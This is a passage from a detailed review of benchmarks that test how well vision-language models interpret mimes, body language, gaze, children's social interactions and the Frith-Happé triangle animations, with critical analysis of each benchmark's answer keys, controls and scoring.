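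Given a figure in front of a photograph of a basketball court, a model could ignore the figure and name whatever people usually do there, or it could detect raised arms and a small jump and use the court to interpret them. The second approach is sensible, since a tennis court does make tennis more likely. But an observer who weighed both kinds of evidence would let a clear movement override an unlikely setting, as the human participants did. The models often didn't, even though the prompt for open answers included a warning that relevant objects and backgrounds might be missing and an instruction to consider only the action. When a figure climbed in front of a concert hall, Gemini answered that the figure was conducting an orchestra.

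The scoring probably exaggerates how much a fitting background photograph helps. With one, Gemini mistook a batter's swing for a pitch, which is the right sport but the wrong movement, and the software can give credit for such mistakes. In multiple choice, the wrong options differ so much in meaning from the right one that often only one of the four suits a setting such as a basketball court. A version with the photograph but no figure would show how many points a model can get from the setting alone, but Cho and colleagues do not report one.

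Action-recognition networks that predate vision-language models also relied on the setting. *Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2021) tested such networks on mimes of 50 activities and observed that a tennis court led them to answer "playing tennis" whatever the people on it were doing. Networks that used body pose were less prone to this error.

As a further control, Cho and colleagues collected 47 live-action clips of the same activities with real props and surroundings, such as a deadlift in a gym with a barbell. The models' multiple-choice scores on these clips were almost perfect, so they could recognize the activities, though some of the clips may have been in their training data, and animation may be less familiar to them than live footage. The clips also exposed a weakness in the scoring of open answers. People scored about 12 points lower on the live action than on the mimes, because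 they described the live action in more detail and the scoring software rejected many of the longer answers.

Most of Gemini's errors came from misreading the movement itself. When Cho and colleagues had it describe the standard mimes before naming them, 54% of its descriptions were partly wrong and 16% were completely wrong. For example, it described a mime of arm curls as someone winding up and throwing a ball. In another 13% of cases, it described the movement correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. These results agree with the low grounding scores in MimeQA, and the standard mimes have no plot or second performer that could explain the errors.

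Giving GPT-4o Mini three solved examples raised its multiple-choice score on the standard version from 41.9% to 74.4%. Its open-ended score fell from 11.6% to 9.3%, so the examples seem to have helped it eliminate options rather than recognise movements. Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the small open models. None then gave a correct open-ended answer, but they were trained on only 36 videos at a time, so this is weak evidence against training.

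*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) uses clips without even a character, only dots at the joints of a moving body, which people readily see as someone walking or dancing. Newer models did poorly on clips of one person. When choosing among three actions, GPT-5 was right 40.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 41.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.1%, where guessing gives 33.3%. People scored about 93%, but that figure comes from two people. The models also received only eight consecutive frames, a fraction of a second at ordinary frame rates, so we can't tell from these scores how well they would read a whole clip.

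### Detecting, knowing and explaining

MIME only tests whether a model can name the action. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Motion2Mind, goes on to the state of mind behind the action. It divides reading body language into three stages. If a man crosses his arms in a meeting, detection means noticing the crossed arms. Knowledge means knowing that crossed arms can accompany feelings such as insecurity. Explanation means working out from the situation whether this man feels insecure or is just comfortable sitting that way.

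For the knowledge stage, Lee and colleagues used *The Dictionary of Body Language* (2018) by Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent who writes popular books on the subject. They took 407 cues (gestures, postures and facial movements) from it, with about five meanings each. In the knowledge test, which involves no video, a language model reads a cue such as "arm crossing" and picks one of four explanations, or reads an explanation and picks the cue. The large models matched or beat both human groups, which were four doctoral candidates in clinical psychology and five graduate students from other fields. In a separate true-or-false test, Qwen2.5 language models with at least 1.5 billion parameters correctly judged 87.5% to 91.1% of the pairs of cue and meaning.

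These results show that the models have learned what Navarro's book, and presumably many texts like it, associates with crossed arms, but not that the associations are true. Lee and colleagues suggest the psychologists struggled because they are used to having context. The psychologists may also not share some of the book's views.

The video part has 1,022 items with four-second clips from sitcoms such as *Friends*, from film channels and from *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. Qwen2.5-VL 32B wrote the first descriptions of what each person was doing, and Lee and colleagues removed any cue without a matching entry in the dictionary. They then inspected a sample of the remaining items, and 35% passed.

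Only the detection tasks are wordless. In the explanation task, the model gets the name of the cue and up to 60 seconds of dialogue along with the clip. Another task uses the dialogue to test whether the model can pick the next spoken line. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for models from 2024 and 2025. Every question has four options, except the yes-or-no question of whether a cue is present.

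| | Pick the cue | Is the cue present? | Explain a meaningful cue | Recognise an invalid cue | Pick the next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | – | 89.0 | 76.3 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| Other students | – | 92.0 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 83.3 |
| o1 | 64.3 | 45.0 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3 | 45.4 | 64.9 | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.6 | 59.2 | 65.2 | 63.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 65.0 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 30.0 | 83.2 |
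| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 67.6 | 32.3 | 65.1 | 29.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 58.8 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| InternVL3 8B | 68.0 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 29.5 | 81.5 |
| InternVL3 2B | 67.0 | 95.6 | 51.3 | 6.5 | 68.9 |

Lee and colleagues report a clear gap between people and models on detection, but only for the yes-or-no version, since they give no human score for the multiple-choice one. People were right about 90% of the time and o1 only 45%. Yet InternVL3 2B scored 95.6%, higher than people, and Lee and colleagues suspect that it was biased towards answering "appears". If such a bias is enough for 95.6%, the cue must be present in nearly every item, so the test would contain hardly any negative controls and would reward a model for answering yes.

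o1 clearly did overlook cues that people saw, including a smile. But the scores do not reveal how often the other models would report a smile that isn't there. The multiple-choice version is harder to pass by always saying yes, and on it the models scored between 58.8% and 68.0%. Even the Qwen model that wrote the first descriptions of the clips picked the right cue only 65% of the time.

The last column shows how much dialogue can contribute. o1 chose the right next line more often than the psychologists did, although it had failed to confirm most of the gestures. Lee and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline, which would show how often a model can choose the right line from the script alone.

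### Conspicuous movements that mean nothing

Some cues in Motion2Mind are easy to see but do not indicate any state of mind. Lee and colleagues call these cues invalid, and the correct answer is that the movement has no psychological meaning in that context. Invalid cues serve as negative controls for the explanation stage.

Qwen2.5-VL 3B read a state of mind into every invalid cue, the 32B version into 70% of them, o1 and GPT-4o into about half, and Gemini 1.5 Flash into 36.5%. The psychologists made this mistake 14% of the time and the other students 27%. When someone was merely sitting forward, o1 chose the explanation that they meant to show empathy. The models rarely made the opposite mistake of dismissing a meaningful cue as invalid.

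On meaningful cues, six of the eight models scored about 65%, slightly above the students from other fields and 10 or 11 points below the psychologists. Almost all of the gap between the models and those students at the explanation stage therefore comes from the invalid cues. The published totals, 81.3% for the psychologists and 62.5% for o1, obscure this and also mix the two kinds of item in different proportions. Working back from the partial scores, about half of the psychologists' items had invalid cues, compared with about one in six of the models'. Each person answered only 50 items, so the human figures are rough.

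The prompt's instruction to "explain the nonverbal action" may encourage over-interpretation by suggesting that there is something to explain. Lee and colleagues did not vary this wording, but they did try methods designed to improve theory of mind. One of them, which has the model take a character's perspective before answering, raised the 32B Qwen model's score on invalid cues from 30% to 40% but lowered its score for picking the next line from 83.2% to 67.0%.

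### Whether gestures have fixed meanings

Motion2Mind's answer key depends on a popular guide, and researchers have criticised the premise behind such guides. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) argues that the term "body language" is misleading because it implies "a relatively invariant rule book" for decoding movements. The word "dog" means much the same thing from one conversation to the next, but a friend who scowls when asked about the weather may be reacting to the weather, the question or yesterday's argument. Gestures also lack a grammar, and most cannot make a statement that is true or false. Patterson and colleagues consider body-language commentary oversimplified and prone to hindsight, though not always wrong. In their view, a movement's meaning depends on the setting, the people involved and what those people are trying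 to achieve.

Some gestures have more fixed meanings than others. Miming a violin resembles playing a real one, which helps explain why MIME's participants, who came from eight countries, agreed so well. Crossed arms may signal insecurity, but they do not resemble it. A person who is cold may cross their arms in the same way, so an observer needs to know more about the scene to tell the difference.

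Lee and colleagues accept much of this. They call the dictionary a proxy, acknowledge that its sources are mainly Western, and describe psychological definitions of nonverbal behaviour as "fluid and debated". To address the problem, they had annotators look at each cue in its scene and choose the dictionary meaning that fitted best, or mark the cue as invalid. A second annotator checked the result. The same gesture can therefore have different correct answers in different clips.

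That refutes the charge that the benchmark treats gestures as code words, but the dictionary still determines which gestures enter the benchmark and which meanings an annotator can choose. According to the answer key for one clip, a man's upturned toes show joyful anticipation. o1 chose the explanation that he had to leave and was marked wrong.

The wrong options also reduce the need for context, because Lee and colleagues chose ones that are far in meaning from everything the dictionary lists for the cue. In a question about crossed arms, for example, the model never has to choose between two possible meanings of crossed arms, and someone who knew the dictionary well could often answer without watching the clip. For the invalid cues, the model has to judge from the scene instead of relying on the dictionary. Most of the models did far worse on these than on the meaningful cues.

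### Emotions from body language in BQA

Another way to get an answer key is to ask many viewers what they see. Crowd workers rated short film clips in the older Body Language Dataset for 26 emotions. *BQA* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) turned 7,632 of these clips into multiple-choice questions and removed the sound. The correct answer is the highest-rated emotion, and the three wrong options come from other groups of emotions. Gemini wrote the questions and screened out those that gave away the answer.

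Three people averaged 85% on a sample of 100 questions. On the full test set, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 61%, GPT-4o 60% and Phi-3.5, the best of the untrained open models, 58%. The clips that Gemini found hard often showed a neutral expression, or a face partly hidden by a hat or sunglasses. Ozaki and colleagues infer that the models look mainly at the face even when the test is about the body. (How far faces reveal emotions is itself in dispute.)

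Some models scored up to 98% when they wrote out their reasoning first, but Ozaki and colleagues warn that the written reasoning often already contained the correct answer. VideoLLaMA2, an open model, rose from 8% to 94% after training on BQA, nine points above the human baseline. Much of that rise came from learning the answer format, which it had not followed before. The answer key is based on viewers' ratings, so the model may have learned which labels the raters tended to give to which kinds of clip, without becoming any better than people at reading body language.

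## Gaze, gesture and reaction in everyday scenes: NEST and GRASP

The questions in MIME and Motion2Mind are about one person's movements. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can follow wordless exchanges between people in everyday footage, as when a child holds up a cup and her mother reaches for it or fails to notice. NEST (Naturalistic Early-childhood Social inTeractions) uses clips of young children, mostly with a caregiver. GRASP (Grounded Reasoning And Social Perception) uses videos of groups.

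### Twelve seconds without sound

Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) introduced NEST in *Before Words, Beyond Speech*. It has 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips, each about 12 seconds long. Child development researchers code such footage by hand, noting who looks, points or reaches and when. The work is slow, and the team wanted to know how much of it a model could do.

Of the clips, 736 come from CHILDES, an archive of recordings from many studies of children, and 316 from ChildPlay, a collection of YouTube videos. The other 156 come from FIND, a programme that coaches caregivers by showing them good moments from their own videos. Software estimated where each person was looking, and Huynh and colleagues cut most clips around moments when two people seemed to be looking at each other or at the same thing. A fifth of the clips came from stretches without such a moment.

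The annotators worked without sound. They recorded who was looking at what, then the setting, then what each person did and when, and finally which actions were responses to other actions. A second person reviewed every annotation. Qwen3-VL 32B then wrote most of the wrong options for the multiple-choice questions.

The questions fall into four levels. *Contextual* questions ask about a person's age, the location and the main activity. *Behavioural* questions ask what someone is doing between two given times. They also ask whether two people are looking at each other, at the same object or at neither, and what the object is. *Interpersonal* questions ask whether one person responded to another, how they responded, and what prompted a reaction. At the *open* level, the model describes the interaction in its own words.

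Even the "why" questions stay close to the visible events. In one about why a child cries, all four options are things the other person has just done with a toy or a hand. The model only has to pick the action that set off the crying, without saying what the child wanted or believed.

### Joint attention as a combination of cues

A toddler looks at a dog and points, and her father turns to look at it too. Psychologists call this joint attention, an early milestone in learning to communicate. Huynh and colleagues argue that a viewer can identify the gaze, the point and the responding look separately, but that joint attention exists only in their combination. A model can therefore fail by missing a cue or by not combining them. NEST includes questions about different layers of the same clip to locate the failure.

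Specialists also combine cues. Shi and Choo (2025), in *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts*, interviewed three speech-language pathologists, who judged joint attention in 25 parent-child videos from gaze, actions and vocal sounds. A model prompted to look for the same cues described them with up to 85% accuracy, but was only about 64% accurate in judging how good the joint attention was. The pathologists also agreed more on the cues than on the quality of the joint attention. This supports NEST's approach of asking about specific cues, although silent clips leave out the vocal sounds.

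NEST's multiple-choice question about shared attention is narrower than the definition behind it, because it tests only whether two people are looking at the same object at a given second. A father and daughter both staring at a television meet that condition without any pointing or answering look. *Automated Detection of Mutual Gaze and Joint Attention in Dual-Camera Settings* (2026) likewise describes joint attention as a child and parent focusing on the same target. A correct answer shows that the model followed two lines of sight, but not that it noticed one person directing the other's attention.

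### Scores of people and models

Five experts who knew the tasks watched the silent clips and answered 664 of the questions. The 17 models answered all the questions on the clips from CHILDES and ChildPlay. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people, the best open model and the better of the two closed models, with each model's text-only baseline beside its score. Most questions have four options, but those on shared attention and on whether someone responded have three.

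| | Humans | Qwen3.5 27B | Text only | GPT-5 mini | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contextual** | 82.1 | 88.5 | 54.8 | 82.6 | 48.1 |
| Age | 87.9 | 87.3 | 47.3 | 86.9 | 47.4 |
| Location | 90.6 | 94.9 | 71.0 | 80.4 | 56.1 |
| Main activity | 67.8 | 83.4 | 46.2 | 80.4 | 40.9 |
| **Behavioural** | 92.4 | 73.7 | 35.4 | 69.3 | 32.8 |
| Object of attention | 88.7 | 91.7 | 48.3 | 84.0 | 44.4 |
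| Shared attention | 93.2 | 62.0 | 26.1 | 60.7 | 21.2 |
| Action at a given time | 95.3 | 67.3 | 31.6 | 63.0 | 32.9 |
| **Interpersonal** | 86.5 | 65.8 | 42.0 | 68.4 | 43.8 |
| Did they respond? | 79.3 | 62.4 | 23.2 | 75.2 | 24.9 |
| Cause | 86.1 | 76.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 58.2 |
| Consequence | 94.0 | 58.3 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 48.3 |

Both closed models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are small and inexpensive, so the scores don't measure what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

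Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than the experts on the contextual level, mainly because of the questions about the main activity, where the experts agreed with the answer key only about two-thirds of the time. In one example, the options include playing with toys, sorting toys into a box and arranging stuffed animals in a line, and a careful viewer could defend more than one. The low human score probably reflects such overlaps more than difficulty seeing what was happening.

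People scored almost 19 points higher than the model on the behavioural level, though not on naming the object of attention. The wording of a question such as what two people are looking at implies that they are looking at the same thing, and the most prominent toy is a good guess. When the model had to determine whether they were looking at the same thing, it scored 62.0%, compared with 93.2% for people.

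One possible reason is that models rely on the direction of the head. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of a person at a table looking at one of several objects, sometimes with the head turned towards a different one. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL did much worse than people, and Zhang and colleagues traced most of the gap to models using the head instead of the eyes. Such a model would have difficulty with a toddler who glances up at her mother while bent over a toy. NEST does not separate eye movements from head movements, so it does not test this explanation.

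Huynh and colleagues also tested software built specifically to track gaze. Two such systems, Gazelle and SemGaze, scored 64.7% and 62.7% on shared attention with about a hundredth of the parameters of Qwen3.5 27B. They would therefore add little compute as components of a larger system, but they beat Qwen by less than three points and also score far below people. The comparison may also favour them, since another gaze estimator selected most of the clips. SemGaze scored only 42.0% on naming the object.

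### Causes, consequences and brief actions

Almost all the models were worse at identifying how someone responded to an action than what had caused a reaction. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a reaction narrows down its possible causes, whereas a child who is offered a toy might respond in many ways. This would be a good explanation if the models had to predict the response, but the clip shows it. Experts scored 94.0% on the questions about responses, higher than on those about causes, though they answered only 36 questions about causes.

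The text-only baselines suggest that the gap between scores on causes and consequences comes from how easily a model can guess the answers from the wording. Qwen3.5 27B scored 18.2 points higher on causes than on consequences without the video and 18.4 points higher with it, so the video helped about equally with both. GPT-5 mini shows nearly the same pattern, as adding the video raised its scores by 12.3 points on causes and 11.3 on consequences. The results are therefore poor evidence that these two models have a special weakness in seeing what follows from an action.

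The models also did better on longer actions. When asked what someone was doing at a given time, they typically scored about 44% if the action lasted less than a second and about 60% if it lasted at least five seconds. Huynh and colleagues suspect that short actions appear in too few of the sampled frames, which is plausible, but they did not test this by changing the frame rate. Errors in locating the given time could also explain the gap, since a model that is off by a second would miss a short action completely but still be within a long one.

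Removing the video lowered accuracy by 32% on average, and replacing it with a transcript of the speech lowered it by 28%. Adding the transcript to the video raised accuracy by only about 1%. Huynh and colleagues conclude that NEST is visual and nonverbal. The video clearly matters, but the small gain from speech is partly due to the design, because the annotators heard no sound and so could not write answers that depended on it. The models received words without sound, so this experiment did not test whether laughter or tone of voice would help.

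The transcript did help with some clips. In one example, a model given the silent video wrongly identified the activity as pretend cooking with toy pots and pans. With the transcript, in which an adult talks about circles, a triangle and finding the right hole, it correctly identified a shape sorter.

### Clips in which nobody reacts

A model could score well on reactions by always predicting one. To catch this, NEST includes 265 clips without a reaction as negative controls. In some, one person does something and the other shows no response, as when a caregiver holds out a toy and the child keeps looking elsewhere. In others, nobody does anything notable. The model is asked whether the second person responded and can answer yes, no or unclear.

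In NEST, the models' mistake was mostly to miss real reactions. Without the video, they tended to assume there was no response and found only 15% to 27% of the real reactions. With the video, they found 54% to 57% of the reactions between a child and an adult, but only 39% to 40% of those between two adults or two children. In Motion2Mind, by contrast, models tended to over-interpret. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, since in NEST the models had to say whether anything happened, while in Motion2Mind they had to give an explanation.

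Huynh and colleagues infer from the difference between pairs that the models use age as a shortcut, expecting a child and an adult to interact. Reactions between two children may also be harder to see, for example when they play side by side and barely look up. Human scores for each kind of pair would help separate the two explanations.

Larger models were not consistently better at this task. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with four billion parameters, scored 68.9%, and the 32-billion version scored 46.9%. Part of the score may therefore depend on how readily a model answers "unclear". That option also makes the comparison with humans uneven, because the human score of 79.3% is based on treating the answers as yes or no.

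### Descriptions for parents

At the open level, an LLM judge splits the annotator's description of a clip into separate claims and counts how many the model's description covers. Recall, the share covered, was 43.8% for GPT-5 mini and 21.9% for Qwen3.5 27B. The open models often wrote only that people were "interacting" or "playing with toys", even for clips where they had answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. The judge is somewhat stricter than human experts, scoring recall at 17.4% on 31 of Qwen's descriptions, compared with the experts' 24.7%.

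Models leave out some details because they haven't learned what to write. Training on 485 descriptions of other clips raised the recall of the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from 11% to 23%, about the same as the 27-billion-parameter version without this training. The same training did not improve the larger model.

Huynh and colleagues then tried a practical task from the FIND programme. Its editors look for moments when a child starts an exchange by doing, saying or looking at something (a "serve") and the adult notices and responds (a "return"). They describe both for the caregiver. This editing takes hours, which limits how many families the programme can reach. For 123 clips chosen by the editors, the model received the video, definitions of the two terms and a description of either the serve or the return, and had to describe the other.

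The two Qwen3.5 models tested had a recall of 10.5% to 15.6% from the video alone, so they would save an editor little work, even with the clip already chosen and half of the exchange explained. Adding sound raised the larger model's recall by 2.9 percentage points for the child's part and by 13.5 for the adult's. The larger gain is about equal to the model's recall from video alone, though Huynh and colleagues present these results as further evidence that sound adds little. Adults often respond to a child by talking, so silent footage leaves out much of their response.

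### Groups of people in GRASP

When a scene has more than two people, a model also has to track who is looking at whom. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 290,000 questions and answers on 46,000 videos totaling 749 hours. About 1,000 further questions form a test set called GRASP-Bench. The footage includes television series, conversations and games in which players try to work out who is lying. People speak in many of these videos, but the questions concern only their gaze and gestures.

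No team could annotate that much footage by hand, so Kim and colleagues automated the annotation. Software gives every person a number and follows them through the video. Twice per second, a gaze estimator predicts the point in the picture each person is looking at. Fixed rules turn these points into events. For example, two people have mutual gaze if each one's gaze point falls on the other's face for at least a second. A person follows another's gaze if they look at the same spot one to two seconds later.

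For joint attention, the software measures how closely people's gaze points cluster. It scales the picture's width and height to 1, finds the median distance *d* of the points from their centre, and calculates a score of *e*<sup>−3*d*</sup>. An event counts as joint attention if the score is at least 0.6 for half a second, which allows a *d* of up to 0.17. With two people, the centre is halfway between their gaze points, so the points can be a third of the picture's width apart. The two people could be looking at different objects, although a later filter removes low-confidence events.

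Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled four kinds of gesture: pointing, showing, giving and reaching. It also turned the combined record of gaze and gestures into questions in 16 categories. The simplest questions ask whom someone is looking at or what gesture they are making. Harder ones ask who looked first, or whom a person was making eye contact with when they started pointing at a card.

Kim and colleagues call this social reasoning, but they tell Gemini not to use words such as "because", "likely" and "feeling" in the answers. GRASP therefore tests whether a model can track the visible evidence for a state of mind and match that evidence to the right person, but not whether it can infer from the evidence what the person thinks or feels.

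### Training a model to name the right people

Kim and colleagues used the large collection to train two open models in two stages. In the first, the models learned from 52,000 examples to list the relevant gaze and gesture events before answering. The second stage used 238,000 multiple-choice questions. The model wrote eight attempts at each question, and the training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

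Most of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and smaller parts depend on the format. A further part, the Social Grounding Reward, depends on whether the model's reasoning mentions the people involved in the event. It equals *P*(1 + *R*), where *P* is the share of the people mentioned who were involved and *R* is the share of those involved who were mentioned. Suppose two of five people make eye contact. Naming exactly those two scores 2, and naming only one of them scores 1.5. Naming all five scores 0.8, so a model gains little by listing everyone in the room.

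The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GRASP-Bench, whose questions have four options. The models date from 2025 and early 2026.

| | Gaze | Gesture | Both together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.2 | 46.5 | 37.3 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 60.4 | 39.0 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.8 | 67.6 | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28.3 | 52.7 | 38.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on GRASP | 46.3 | 58.0 | 48.1 | 50.4 |
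| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.8 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained on GRASP | 48.0 | 64.4 | 45.6 | 52.6 |

Gemini had the highest gesture score, but it also produced the gesture labels used for the answer key, so it may get credit for repeating its own mistakes.

Kim and colleagues give no human accuracy score, but four people checked about a quarter of the test questions. They judged 74.2% of these valid, meaning that the video supported the answer and the question was unambiguous. They judged only 65.6% of the gaze questions valid, and only 42.9% of those about the order of gaze events. If the whole test set is similar, someone who answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 81%. The models' low gaze scores therefore partly reflect errors in the answer key, but a model could score well above Claude's 30.2% despite those errors.

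Training with the usual rewards for correct answers and format brought Qwen3-VL to 41.1% and Qwen3.5 to 44.6%. The full method added another eight or nine points. It includes both the reward for naming the right people and a small reward for listing gaze and gestures separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Longer reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5 9B, which scored 43.0% when it answered directly and 31.7% in its "thinking" mode.

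Questions often give the numbers of the people involved, so a model might earn the grounding reward by copying them. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers in the questions and options but not in the video. The trained models' scores fell to about 32%, which shows that they connect the numbers in the text to the people on screen, but not that they follow where those people look.

The trained models gained 12.1 and 9.6 points on GRASP-Bench, but their average scores on three other benchmarks about conversations and television scenes rose by only 0.1 to 1.7 points. The same automated process produced the training and GRASP-Bench questions, so the models may have learned its definitions of gaze events, including the loose one for joint attention, along with any real skill at following a glance.

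## Moving triangles: the Frith-Happé animations

Unlike the clips in NEST and GRASP, the Frith-Happé animations contain no faces, toys or furniture that could help a model guess. Two triangles, one large and one small, move silently around a screen, and the viewer says what is happening. The psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé developed the animations in 2000, in the tradition of Heider and Simmel's film.

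### Coaxing, chasing and drifting

The original set has twelve clips of 34 to 45 seconds, four of each type. In the mental-state clips, one triangle tries to influence what the other thinks or feels. *Theory of Mind and Emotional Awareness in Chronic Somatoform Pain Patients* lists their themes as surprising, coaxing, mocking and seducing. In the goal-directed clips, the triangles fight, follow, chase or dance, which a viewer can recognise without considering what either of them thinks. In the random clips, they only drift and bounce, so these serve as negative controls. (The labels are the researchers' own, and The Transmitter's *People’s perceptions of ‘social’ animations don’t always square with researchers’ labels* describes viewers who see the clips differently.)

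The examiner asks for a description and, as *What Do You Have in Mind?* explains, avoids any question that might suggest an answer. The test therefore measures whether people mention states of mind unprompted.

Raters then give each description two scores. Intentionality, from 0 to 5, measures how far the description attributes states of mind to the triangles. *A psychometric investigation of the multiple-choice version of Animated Triangles Task* gives "They just move around" as an example of a 0, and saying that the big triangle tries to persuade the small one as an example of a 5. Appropriateness, from 0 to 3, measures how well the description fits the plot.

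A viewer who says the triangles in the coaxing clip are angry and fighting has attributed an emotion to them, but the wrong one, so the description loses points for appropriateness. Descriptions should score high on appropriateness for every clip, but they should not score high on intentionality for the random clips.

### What the test was built for

Frith and Happé's test grew out of autism research. False-belief tasks such as Sally and Ann can reveal difficulties in young autistic children, but many older autistic people pass them and still find social life hard. *Do animated triangles reveal a marked difficulty among autistic people* (Wilson, 2021) describes the animations as one of several more advanced tests that researchers devised for this reason. The animations don't require reading facial expressions, and the control clips show whether a person has trouble with moving shapes in general.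 If autism involves a specific difficulty with understanding minds, autistic people should do worse on the mental-state clips and about as well as others on the rest.

A small 2002 study by Castelli and colleagues seemed to confirm this. On the mental-state clips, ten typically developing adults averaged 4.3 for intentionality and 1.7 for appropriateness, while ten autistic adults averaged 2.9 and 0.5. The mean appropriateness scores were 5.75 standard deviations apart, so the two groups' scores hardly overlapped.

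Later studies found much more overlap between the scores of autistic and non-autistic people. Wilson combined 33 papers with data on more than 3,000 people and found that autistic people scored 0.62 standard deviations lower on the mental-state clips. If scores are normally distributed, an autistic person picked at random would outscore a non-autistic one about one time in three. Autistic people also scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on both kinds of control clip. Wilson attributes part of the difference to general information processing, and found signs that publication bias had inflated the published gaps.

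The gap is reliable. Livingston, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Further developing the Frith-Happé animations*, found it again with an online multiple-choice version. But the clips may be part of the cause. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* describes an experiment by Edey and colleagues in which autistic and non-autistic people made their own triangle animations. Each group had similar trouble with the other group's animations.

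Psychologists still disagree about what such results imply about autism. LaCroix argued in 2026 for rejecting the idea that autistic people have a theory-of-mind disability. A reply, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, objects that many meta-analyses support that idea.

### Nine models and sixteen stills

In August 2026, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues) gave the test to nine models from six companies. It used versions of the twelve clips that Dureux, Zanini and colleagues had re-edited for experiments with people and monkeys in *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets* (2023). Each clip lasts about 20 seconds.

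Zhang and colleagues showed the models each clip as a single image instead of a video. They took sixteen evenly spaced frames, roughly one every 1.25 seconds, and arranged them in a four-by-four grid, numbered from 1 to 16 in order. They then asked what happens in the animation, without naming the type of clip or using words for mental states.

Three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B) scored the descriptions. The judges were told each clip's type and intended plot, as the human raters had been in 2002, but not which model had written the description. Zhang and colleagues ran every clip three times with every model.

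The table gives average intentionality, then average appropriateness. The human scores for the goal-directed and random clips are calculated from the distances Zhang and colleagues report between the models' scores and the human averages.

| Clips | Nine models | Typically developing adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state | 2.31 / 0.94 | 4.3 / 1.7 | 2.9 / 0.5 |
| Goal-directed | 1.97 / 1.98 | 2.4 / 1.7 | 2.4 / 1.3 |
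| Random | 0.92 / 2.57 | 0.5 / 1.8 | 0.8 / 1.5 |

Typically developing adults scored 1.9 points higher for intentionality when the triangles coaxed or mocked each other than when they chased or fought. The models scored only about 0.3 higher. They described coaxing in much the same terms as chasing, but distinguished both from random drifting.

### Distances to two groups of people

To compare models with people, Zhang and colleagues treat each pair of scores as a point on a plane and measure the straight line between points. On the mental-state clips, the models' average lies 1.99 below that of typically developing adults for intentionality and 0.76 below it for appropriateness. The distance is √(1.99² + 0.76²) = 2.13. From the autistic adults, the differences are 0.59 and 0.44, and the distance is 0.73. (The paper's abstract says the models are "more than three times closer" to the autistic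 average, but these figures make it 2.9 times.)

| | Intentionality | Appropriateness | Distance to typically developing adults | Distance to autistic adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 | 1.59 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 0.48 |
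| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 3.31 | 1.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 3.64 | 1.93 |

All nine models are closer to the mean for autistic adults. Zhang and colleagues stress that these comparisons are "geometric distances to published group means, not clinical assessments".

Even as a description, "nearer to the autistic adults" is not very informative, because the autistic average is the lower of the two on both scales and any sufficiently poor set of answers is closer to it. A model that scored zero on everything would be 2.94 from the autistic adults and 4.62 from the others. Grok 4.3 counts as nearer to the autistic adults because it scored far below both groups. The two best models lie between the groups on both scales.

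The autistic average also comes from only ten people, in a study where the gap between autistic and typically developing adults was about nine times as large as Wilson's pooled estimate. A larger and more typical sample would probably put the two human averages closer together, leaving most of the models some distance from both. The comparison with typically developing adults depends less on the choice of study. Every model scored below their average on both scales, by at least 1.2 points for intentionality, though that average also comes from only ten people.

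The ranking of the models is less certain than the gap. Each score in the second table is an average over four clips, so one extra point on one clip raises it by 0.25. The top five models' intentionality scores are within 0.42 of each other, a difference of less than two points in total across the four clips.

### Reversed, numbered and single frames

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the sixteen frames, so that the cell numbered 1 showed the end of the clip. They ran this control once with four models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. On the mental-state clips, average intentionality fell from 2.65 to 2.56, and appropriateness from 1.08 to 1.06.

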